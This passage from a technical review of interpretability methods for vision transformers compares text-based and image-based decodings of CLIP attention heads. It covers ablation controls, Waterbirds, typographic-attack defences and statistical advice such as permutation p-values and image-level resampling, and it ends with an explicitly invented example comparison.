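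| (1, −1) | (6, 8) | 0.990 |

The first head matches the output's direction exactly, but removing it causes no measurable loss because cosine similarity ignores length. The third head writes against the photograph's content, and removing it causes the largest loss. The score for the photograph's caption would distinguish these cases, because removing a head that supports the caption lowers the score and removing one that opposes it raises the score.

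It is also unclear how much the test depends on the generated pictures. Takatsuki and colleagues measured resemblance in the encoder's output space. They may have compared the photograph's embedding with the steered vector itself, in which case the test did not involve the generator. If they instead encoded the finished picture, a generator that follows its input closely would still return roughly the same vector. Repeating the test with the steered vectors alone would show whether the pictures affect the result. If the correlation were equally strong, the test would support the steering procedure but not the pictures.

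### Clear pictures from heads that hardly matter

Removing a head with a close resemblance did not always cause a large loss. Takatsuki and colleagues suggest that this variation reflects the Hydra effect, first described in language models, in which other components compensate for a missing one. Such compensation is possible only if later components can react to the removal, so the ablations probably measured total effects, although the pictures show direct ones.

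A simpler explanation is that some of these heads write very little. DSL's high steering strength largely hides this, as derived earlier. The two explanations are easy to tell apart. Suppose head P adds 2 to a score and later components restore 1.8 of this when P is missing, while head Q adds 0.2 in the same direction and nothing compensates for its loss.

| Head | Length of its output | Loss with later components fixed | Loss with later components free |
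|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two heads could produce similar pictures at a steering strength of 100, and an ordinary ablation gives the same loss for both. Ablating them while holding later components fixed would distinguish them, as would reporting the length of each head's output. Takatsuki and colleagues report neither, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

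A head's depth limits how much the model can compensate for its removal. If the head is in the last layer, only that layer's MLP can still react, whereas L36H4 has eleven more layers above it. If many of the heads that have clear pictures but do little harm when removed are in the last layer, compensation is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Removing an added object

In the second test, Takatsuki and colleagues added a flower to their ImageNet photographs and decoded the heads with DSL. They then asked LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, whether the main subject of each head's picture was a clearly visible flower. They ablated the heads for which it answered "yes", from the top layer down. If the pictures are right, the model's output should move back towards its output for the photograph without the flower.

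Takatsuki and colleagues compared this selection with two others. The first, modelled on an automated method for finding circuits, chose heads whose removal moved the model's output closer to the clean output, so it required knowing the answer in advance. They describe this as theoretically optimal, although judging heads one at a time could miss pairs that matter only together. The second was a random control that removed the same number of heads from each layer, drawn from those that had received a "no". They repeated the draw 50 times.

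Removing the heads that DSL identified moved the output almost as far towards the clean photograph as the near-optimal selection did, and consistently further than the random control did. The results were similar for a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence.

This test gives considerably better evidence than the first. The judge model was given only the pictures, and the control rules out that removing arbitrary heads from those layers would have worked. The score also depends partly on specificity, because ablating heads that carry the rest of the photograph would generally move the output away from the clean one.

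However, the control does not match the heads by the length of their output vectors. Heads whose pictures clearly show a flower may have longer output vectors than heads whose pictures are noisy. A stricter control would use heads whose pictures clearly show something other than a flower. One could also add a flower and a clock to the same photograph, remove the flower heads, and track the scores for both captions. The flower score should fall much more than the clock score, and removing the clock heads should have the opposite effect.

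Both tests used one encoder and eight photographs. The text doesn't specify whether the ablations replaced outputs with zero or with an average. The yes-or-no question tests only the main subject of each picture, so a head picture could pass because it shows a flower even if the generator supplied its colour, pose and background.

### Waterbirds

The best-known ablation test for text decodings uses Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Classifiers often rely on the background and mistake a landbird over water for a waterbird. The standard measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

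Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked every head that seemed to represent a geographical or image location, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials. In ViT-L/14, ablating the marked heads raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% for the best random trial.

The accuracies for the four groups are more informative. In ViT-L/14, accuracy rose by 25.2 points for landbirds over water and by 11.6 points for waterbirds on land. For birds on their usual background, it changed by no more than 1 point. This pattern is expected if the "location" label is correct, since the background misleads the model only when it doesn't match the bird.

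The background gap summarizes this pattern. It is the accuracy for a type of bird on its usual background minus the accuracy on the other background. The gaps below, in percentage points, are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Gap for waterbirds | Gap for landbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Best random trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 22.6 → −1.1 | 50.5 → 36.8 | 45.6% → 57.5% | 52.3% |
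| ViT-L/14 | 26.9 → 14.3 | 47.1 → 22.0 | 47.7% → 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 32.6 → 19.0 | 25.4 → 10.1 | 37.2% → 43.3% | 37.0% |

In ViT-H/14, the intervention shrank both background gaps by more than 13 points, about as much as it shrank the gap for waterbirds in ViT-L/14. It still seems to have mostly failed by worst-group accuracy, which is low because ViT-H/14 misclassifies many waterbirds on either background. The background gap is therefore the better test of a location label, although worst-group accuracy is more informative about whether the edited classifier is useful.

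The random trials show that the size of an improvement can be misleading. Removing ten random heads from ViT-L/14, which requires no labels, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 points in the best of five trials. The chosen heads produced a much larger gain of 25 points, but that gain should be compared with the random result rather than with zero.

The test also can't distinguish between different labels related to the background. If a head labelled "location" actually responds to vegetation or the colour of water, removing it should help just as much. A person also had to decide which heads to remove. The top five phrases for L22H13 are all places, so that choice is easy. The list for L21H14 includes Beijing, Ecuador and the Greek islands, but also "Cheerful adolescents" and "Dreamy haze". Gandelsman and colleagues don't list the heads they removed.

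#### The 2026 comparison

Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment with SITH. They asked GPT-5-mini to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly the five phrases for each writing direction related to background or location, then set the strength of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero. They also reran TextSpan with zero-ablation, because mean-ablation needs images to calculate the averages and SITH uses no images.

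| Worst-group accuracy, ViT-L/14 | 2023 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 47.7% | 47.9% |
| Random removal | 57.7% (ten heads, best of five trials) | 45.1% (single directions, average of five) |
| TextSpan | 72.9% (mean-ablation) | 68.0% (zero-ablation) |
| SITH | Not tested | 70.6% |

Gentile and colleagues attribute SITH's lead over TextSpan to removing parts of a head instead of the whole head. The lead is 2.6 points, but TextSpan's result differs by 4.9 points between the two experiments. If the type of ablation explains that difference, it affects the result more than the choice of method does, and TextSpan with mean-ablation would beat the published SITH result.

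That explanation is only tentative, because the 2023 selection was never published and readers can't confirm that both experiments removed the same heads. It is also slightly unclear how the 2023 experiment removed them, because the main text of Gandelsman and colleagues describes mean-ablation, but the caption for their overall accuracies refers to zeroing the heads' direct effects. The 2026 comparison also changes both what was removed and who chose it, since people chose the heads for the original TextSpan experiment and a language model chose the directions for SITH. A better test of whether finer edits help would have the same judge choose both heads and directions, and would ablate both in the same way.

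The two results for random removal are not comparable either, because they differ in what was removed and in whether they are for the best trial or the average.

### Edits that do little harm and little good

Gentile and colleagues also edited directions that their method labelled as unsafe, such as those related to nudity or violence. They tested the edited model on pairs of safe and unsafe images and captions. A retrieval counted as successful if the safe item appeared among the top ten results, even when the query was unsafe.

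| Query | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1% | 74.5% |
| Safe image | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| Unsafe caption | 29.3% | 29.5% |
| Unsafe image | 38.9% | 40.4% |

The edit barely affected either safe or unsafe queries. An edit that does nothing would have no side effects, so having few side effects is evidence of specificity only if the edit also clearly affects its target. Much larger improvements are possible, since Safe-CLIP, which was trained specifically for this purpose, reached 46.3% for unsafe captions and 62.3% for unsafe images.

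This weak result supports the "unsafe" labels much less than Waterbirds supports the "background" ones. It doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because the edit changed only the last four layers of the image encoder, and the text encoder could still fully represent the unsafe content.

In a third experiment, Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions whose phrases were related to a classification task and weakened the others. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures, while random rescaling lowered it slightly on all three. The gains are consistent but too small to provide much evidence about any individual label.

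### Important heads that are not specific

*Head Pursuit* (NeurIPS 2025) contains one of the clearest tests of specificity. It tests heads in the language-model layers of text-generating systems, not in image encoders, but the design would work for either. The procedure starts with a list of words for a concept, such as country names. It ranks heads by how much of the variance in their outputs these words explain, then inverts the sign of the top heads' outputs.

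The first experiment used Mistral-7B, a language model, and trivia questions, about 6% of which had a country name as the answer. The heads were chosen using separate training questions. The controls were ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the chosen set and no heads in common with it.

Inverting eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on the country questions. Performance on the other questions declined more gradually, and inverting the random sets had no significant effect. For comparison, the experiment also inverted heads selected with the logit lens for giving high average scores to country names. This reduced performance on both kinds of question equally.

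The logit-lens heads would have passed a test that measured only the country questions. They were important to the model, but the label "countries" did not describe why. The same mistake can happen when decoding heads in vision transformers, because a head that writes a long vector can score highly for many phrases at once.

*Head Pursuit* did not always outperform the logit lens. In a test on prompts designed to provoke offensive replies, inverting eight heads reduced the number of toxic responses to 83% of the original with *Head Pursuit* and 81% with the logit lens. Inverting 32 heads reduced it to 49% and 68%, respectively. A comparison using only one number of heads could therefore have favoured either method.

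Lower accuracy on tasks other than the target can also help correct a label. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, inverting the heads chosen for handwritten digits or house numbers also reduced accuracy on traffic signs, which look very different but often contain numbers. This suggests that these heads need a broader label than "handwritten digits".

In the captioning experiments, inverting 16 colour heads removed only the word "pink" from the caption "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater". Across the test set, colour words almost disappeared, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. This effect on the wording is highly specific, but it doesn't show that the model no longer represents the sweater's colour. Asking the model whether the sweater is pink or blue would test that.

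### Why removing one head often does little

Ablating a single head can fail to confirm a correct decoding. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked vision–language models to name the main object in a photograph, and used a form of mean-ablation to block the flow of image information through one head at a time. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score.

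They therefore ablated many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

Each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is ablated, $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score for the answer, and $\theta$ contains one importance value per head. The score is scaled to be 0 when all heads are ablated and 1 when all are intact.

A small example shows why this works better. Suppose two heads carry the same information, and the model answers correctly as long as at least one is intact. Removing either alone has no effect, so single-head ablation gives both an importance of 0. Over all four combinations of intact and removed heads, the average score is 1 when either head is intact and 0.5 when that head is removed, so the linear model gives each an importance of 0.5.

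The fitted models explained more than 77% of the variance on average in each of ten vision-language models. Kim and colleagues also found that preventing the model from producing the answer required removing many more heads than were needed to produce it. A small set of important heads restored most of the score when everything else was ablated, but when that same set was removed from the intact model, other heads could still produce the answer.

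These heads belong to the language model, so the percentages don't carry over to CLIP's image encoder. Redundancy is a problem for image encoders too, especially the ImageNet-trained models in which Balasubramanian and colleagues found useful features spread across many layers. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence against its label. The evidence is stronger if removing all the heads with that label also has little effect.

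### When removing heads improves the model

Removing a head can also improve a model. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) weakened each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP, one at a time, and measured how well the model retrieved images from captions. They scored retrieval by the average share of correct images found among the top one, five and ten results. The best single removal raised this score from 79.9% to 81.1%, and removing every head that had been harmful on its own raised it to 82.5%. On separate test images, removing the same group of heads raised the score from 81.1% to 82.6%.

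Their intervention, attention reweighting, is milder than a full ablation. It multiplies the attention to image patches by 0.1 and rescales the weights so they sum to one again. If the class token gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to the patches, the new shares are about 71% and 29%. The head still produces an output, but much less of it comes from the image.

Whether a head is harmful depends on the task. On another dataset, Lin and colleagues' optimized selection of heads raised the share of correct first results from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% for other images. They chose the heads by performance alone and never decoded them. An improvement after removal therefore doesn't confirm a label unless the label also predicts which images will get better results and which will get worse ones, as "location" did for the four groups in Waterbirds.

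### Heads that respond to written text

Written text in images makes this kind of prediction easy to test. In a typographic attack, someone writes a word such as "Goose" on a photograph of a cat, and CLIP may then classify it as a goose. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads responsible for these errors in five CLIP encoders. They added words to 1,280 ImageNet photographs, so they knew which patches contained text.

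For each head in the last fifth of the layers, they sampled random directions $u$ in the head's output space and asked which patches contributed most to each direction. The contribution of patch $j$ to token $i$ is

$$A_{ij}\left(V_j(u) - F_i(u)\right)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that the token pays to the patch, $V_j(u)$ is the patch's strength along $u$, and $F_i(u)$ is the head's total output along $u$. If a head divides its attention equally between a text patch with strength 4 and a cat patch with strength 0, its output is 2. The text patch then scores $0.5 \times (4 - 2) = 1$ and the cat patch scores −1. Averaged over many directions and images, high scores for text patches identify a head that mainly passes on text.

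They then made the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads. ViT-bigG/14's accuracy on one set of attacked photographs rose from 61.0% to 75.7%, and the share it classified by the written word fell from 32.5% to 15.3%. All five encoders improved on all four sets of attacked images, and their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

The number of heads made a difference. The table shows the results for ViT-H/14 with three selection thresholds.

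| Heads suppressed | Accuracy on attacked images | Classified by the written word | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

Without any intervention, accuracy on the attacked images was 53.4%. Intervening on four heads gave more than half of the improvement, and going from 15 heads to 24 added almost nothing. A fairly small group of heads therefore probably carries most of the text information that misleads the model. The main comparisons are with other defences, so a comparison with randomly chosen heads from the same layers would still be useful.

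The procedure finds text heads without a text pool or an image generator, so it is a good independent check on methods that use either. In ViT-L/14, it should select L22H8, the head that TextSpan describes with five letters. DSL also decodes the ViT-bigG/14 architecture, so one could use it to decode the heads selected there on a photograph of a cat with "Goose" written on it. If the selected heads produced pictures of geese or lettering and the other heads produced pictures of cats, the two methods would support each other.

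Another 2026 paper by the same researchers, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, suppresses each selected head only when its output is unusually long compared with its output on images without text. This kept the protection against attacks and reduced the loss of performance on ordinary images to almost zero in all five encoders. Output length, which DSL largely discards, was enough to show when a text head was active.

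## Planning and reporting a comparison

Many doubts about the published tests arise because researchers made choices after seeing results or left out controls. Researchers can prevent most of these doubts with little extra work by planning the comparison before decoding anything.

### Claims, models, heads and images

The plan starts with the claim to be drawn from each decoding and the result that would refute it. TextSpan and DSL describe different things about a head, so a fair comparison has to derive the same kind of claim from both, such as "this head adds information about snow." That claim fails if the head's output is the same for snowy and snowless photographs, or if removing the head's contribution doesn't change how the model separates them.

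*Position* (2026) proposes disclosure rules for interpretability papers and recommends that researchers test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or state what finding would count against it. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which learned rules survive a model's pretraining, is a good example of such planning. The researchers committed every metric, threshold and predicted direction to version control before reading the data. They then listed which predictions passed, which failed and which they couldn't score. They had also named in advance the results that would count as refutations, and two of the seven applicable ones occurred. Exploratory work doesn't need this much planning, but researchers can't test a claim on the same images that suggested it.

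The choice of model depends largely on which methods are being compared. ViT-bigG/14, for example, works with both TextSpan and DSL. Two text methods should use the same text pool, and two image methods should use the same generator, starting noise and number of denoising steps. All methods should be given the same photographs and a similar amount of tuning.

The rule for choosing heads must also be set before the results are seen. Suppose a method's pictures were meaningless, but 1% of the 768 heads in ViT-bigG/14 got a convincing one by luck. That would be about eight heads, enough to fill a figure of the best six. Decoding every head in a few chosen layers avoids this problem, as does decoding the same number of randomly selected heads from each layer.

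Photographs should be a random sample that varies in the property of interest, split into a development set and a held-out set. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), which studies vision-language models, selects heads on one half of its data and ablates them on the other, using averages from the first half for mean-ablation. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses a validation set to choose thresholds and layers for its image classifiers.

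One measure each of fidelity, correctness and causal effect is enough if the plan names them. Someone who calculates ten measures and reports three can usually find three that favour their preferred method. Small analytical choices can also change the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) looked for the connections that a language model uses to fill in a year later than one already given. They ran the analysis in two ways, changing how they combined scores across inputs and what they substituted for a removed activation. Of all the connections found, only 8.6% appeared in both sets of results. It is therefore worth repeating the main analysis with one or two reasonable alternatives, such as zero-ablation in place of mean-ablation.

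### Choosing controls

Random heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because late heads usually have larger direct effects in CLIP. Yasser and colleagues did this for a set with two heads in layer 21 and one each in layers 22 and 23, and repeated the draw ten times.

Matching random heads to the selected heads by layer alone may not be enough. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) adds a second control that also matches heads by how much they attend to the image. One set of selected heads beat all 20 random sets matched on both properties but not all 20 matched by layer alone, so the result depended on the control. In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), which looks for heads that compare two images, attention-matched heads closed about 40% of the gap between random and selected heads in one comparison and did about as well as random heads in three others.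 For a decoding, the length of a head's output vector is probably the most important property to match after layer, since a long vector can affect both the decoding and the ablation.

Random directions must be chosen with similar care, because a direction that the model hardly uses is too weak a baseline. *Seen but Unsaid* draws its random directions from the 256 principal components with the most variance and uses the same steering strength for them as for the direction being tested.

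Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment in which simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT. If a decoding of an attention head has only been shown to beat guessing, it could also reflect the architecture and the input rather than anything the network learned.

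### What random controls can prove

If $b$ of $n$ random sets do at least as well as the selected heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{n + 1}$$

If $b$ of $n$ random sets of heads score at least as high as the selected heads, the p-value is $(b+1)/(n+1)$. This is the probability of ranking at least this high if the selected heads were just another random set. Leaving out the 1s could give a p-value of zero, and Phipson and Smyth (2016) show in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* that many software packages make this error. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, however large the effect.

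| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value | Expected best set, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 2.2 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 2.8 |

Gandelsman and colleagues ran five random trials in their Waterbirds experiment, so their p-value could not have been below 0.17. Five trials are too few to claim statistical significance, but the 50 that Takatsuki and colleagues ran are enough. The small number of trials doesn't make the Waterbirds result doubtful, because the p-value depends only on the ranking, not on the size of the selected heads' lead.

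The last column, which assumes that the random results follow a bell curve, shows why comparing the selected heads with the average random trial differs from comparing them with the best one. The first comparison measures how much better the selected heads are than a typical set, while the second tests whether they beat every set tried, which becomes harder with more trials. Publishing all the random results, or at least their median and range, lets readers make both comparisons.

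Testing every head separately takes far more random draws than testing one group of heads. With 768 heads, the simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.000065. A p-value that low would require at least 15,359 draws per head. It is easier to select one group of heads on the development photographs and test it once on the held-out ones.

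### Counting images instead of points

Eight photographs and 768 heads give 6,144 points on a scatter plot but only eight independent images. If a photograph is unusually easy to decode, its scores may be high for hundreds of heads at once. For an average over $k$ images and $m$ heads, where two heads' scores on the same image have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent points is

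$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 6,144 points are worth about 79. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 16.

The remedy is to resample by image. The evaluator draws images at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeps all the heads' results for each image together, and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *Inference Dynamics* resamples this way. Ren, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-wise Semantic Enrichment via Residual Rotation for Vision-Language Models*, resampled individual records instead and acknowledge that this ignores the dependence between records from the same image. One of their sets had 1,000 records from 908 images.

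Resampling can't make up for too few images. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a margin of error for the average of any score between 0 and 1. At 95% confidence it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

for $n$ independent images. The margin is 0.48 for eight images and 0.14 for 100, and a margin of 0.05 takes 738. This is a worst case, and scores that vary little need fewer images.

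The formula also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of images, $n$, in advance. Checking the result after every batch and stopping once it looks good makes false positives more likely. Asiaee describes intervals that remain valid under repeated checking, but fixing $n$ is simpler.

### An invented comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know which heads in the last four layers of ViT-bigG/14 add information about snow, and whether TextSpan or DSL is better at finding them. They decode all 64 heads in those layers. They collect 200 photographs, half of them snowy, and divide them evenly into a development set and a held-out set. With four seeds for each head and photograph, DSL generates 51,200 pictures, which takes about 28 hours at two seconds each.

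Each method gives every head a snow score based on the development photographs. For TextSpan, raters who don't know the hypothesis mark which of the head's first ten phrases concern snow, and the score is the variance along those phrases. For DSL, a judge model marks which decoded pictures contain snow. The score is the share with snow among pictures decoded from snowy photographs, minus the share among those decoded from the other photographs. People check a sample of the judge's answers.

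The team then applies three measures to the held-out photographs:

- Fidelity is how often a decoding leads back to the right photograph out of ten. The team adds up the three phrases that score highest on the photograph, or records the same head's output on the generated picture. They then find the photograph on which the head's output was most similar.
- Correctness is how well the outputs of the eight heads with the highest snow scores separate snowy from snowless photographs, measured by AUC.
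- Causal effect is the rank correlation between the heads' snow scores and the damage from ablating them. The damage is how much mean-ablating a head's direct effect narrows the gap between snowy and snowless photographs in the model's output.

The team measures the gap along the line between the average snowy and the average snowless output, both taken from the development photographs. Using the caption "snow" to define the line instead would favour TextSpan, which chooses its phrases with the same text encoder.

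Rank correlation compares two orderings. Without ties it is

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of heads and $d$ is the difference between a head's two ranks. Take five heads that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by damage. If TextSpan ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. If DSL ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the sum is 14 and the correlation is 0.3.

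| Measure (invented results) | TextSpan | DSL | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 4.3 | None |
| Fidelity | 34% | 43% | 15% and 18%, using another head's decoding |
| Correctness (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.59, random heads from the same layers |
| Rank correlation with damage | 0.52 | 0.33 | About 0, shuffled snow scores |
| Random sets at least as damaging as the top eight heads | 0 of 99 | 5 of 99 | Same number of heads per layer |

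The team resamples the held-out photographs 10,000 times, keeping the snow scores fixed. The intervals for the rank correlation are 0.38 to 0.63 for TextSpan and 0.17 to 0.47 for DSL. These overlap, but the team tests both methods on the same photographs, so it also calculates the difference between the correlations in each resample. That difference is 0.19, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.31, so TextSpan predicts damage better. Asiaee recommends such paired comparisons because they often have much less noise than two separate estimates. The intervals for DSL's leads in fidelity (4 to 14 percentage points) and correctness (0.02 to 0.12) also exclude zero.

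In the random control, the p-value is 0.01 (1/100) for TextSpan's eight heads and 0.06 (6/100) for DSL's. These p-values compare each selection only with chance, so the paired interval is needed to judge whether one method is better than the other.

DSL therefore does better on readability, fidelity and correctness but worse on causal effect, probably because its high steering strength hides how large each head's output is. The pictures would be better for finding heads that respond to snow, and the phrases for choosing heads to remove. Multiplying DSL's snow scores by the length of each head's output might remove this disadvantage, but the team got that idea from these results and would need new photographs to test it.

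The raters found no clear theme in 21 of the 64 phrase lists and 13 of the 64 sets of pictures. The team reports the corresponding heads and keeps them in every average, because dropping them would leave each method with a different and easier set of heads.

### Software

ViT-Prisma is an open-source library with many of the tools needed for a comparison on vision transformers. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes support for more than 75 image and video models, including CLIP, DINO and the Kandinsky encoder. The library can record a model's internal vectors, change them during a run, apply the logit lens and display attention maps. It also includes small transformers with one to four layers, some without MLPs, for checking a new decoding procedure before moving to 768 heads. Takatsuki and colleagues have published their code for DSL.

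NNsight also supports interventions but isn't specific to vision. TransformerLens does a similar job for language models, and ViT-Prisma keeps its naming conventions. With any of these tools, a useful first check is that the separate contributions add up to the model's actual output. Matched controls and resampling may need extra code, but resampling can reuse stored results without rerunning the model.

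### Reading someone else's comparison

A paper's conclusion can be much stronger than its results. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) evaluates interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading the text. In one example, the documentation reported strong support for a hypothesis about a circuit, a small part of a model that supposedly performs a task. In testing, the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the baseline.

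*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends guidelines for catching such problems but warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The questions below can expose a weak comparison, but good answers don't prove that a decoding is right.

- What result would have counted against the decoding?
- How many heads did the researchers decode, and how did they choose the ones they show?
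- Did they select and test the heads on different images?
- How many independent images did they use, and did they resample by image?
- Do the random heads match the selected ones by layer and, ideally, by output length?
- How many random sets did they try, and do they report the average or the best?
- Would the result change if someone swapped the phrases or pictures between heads?
- How many heads were unreadable, and do the averages include them?
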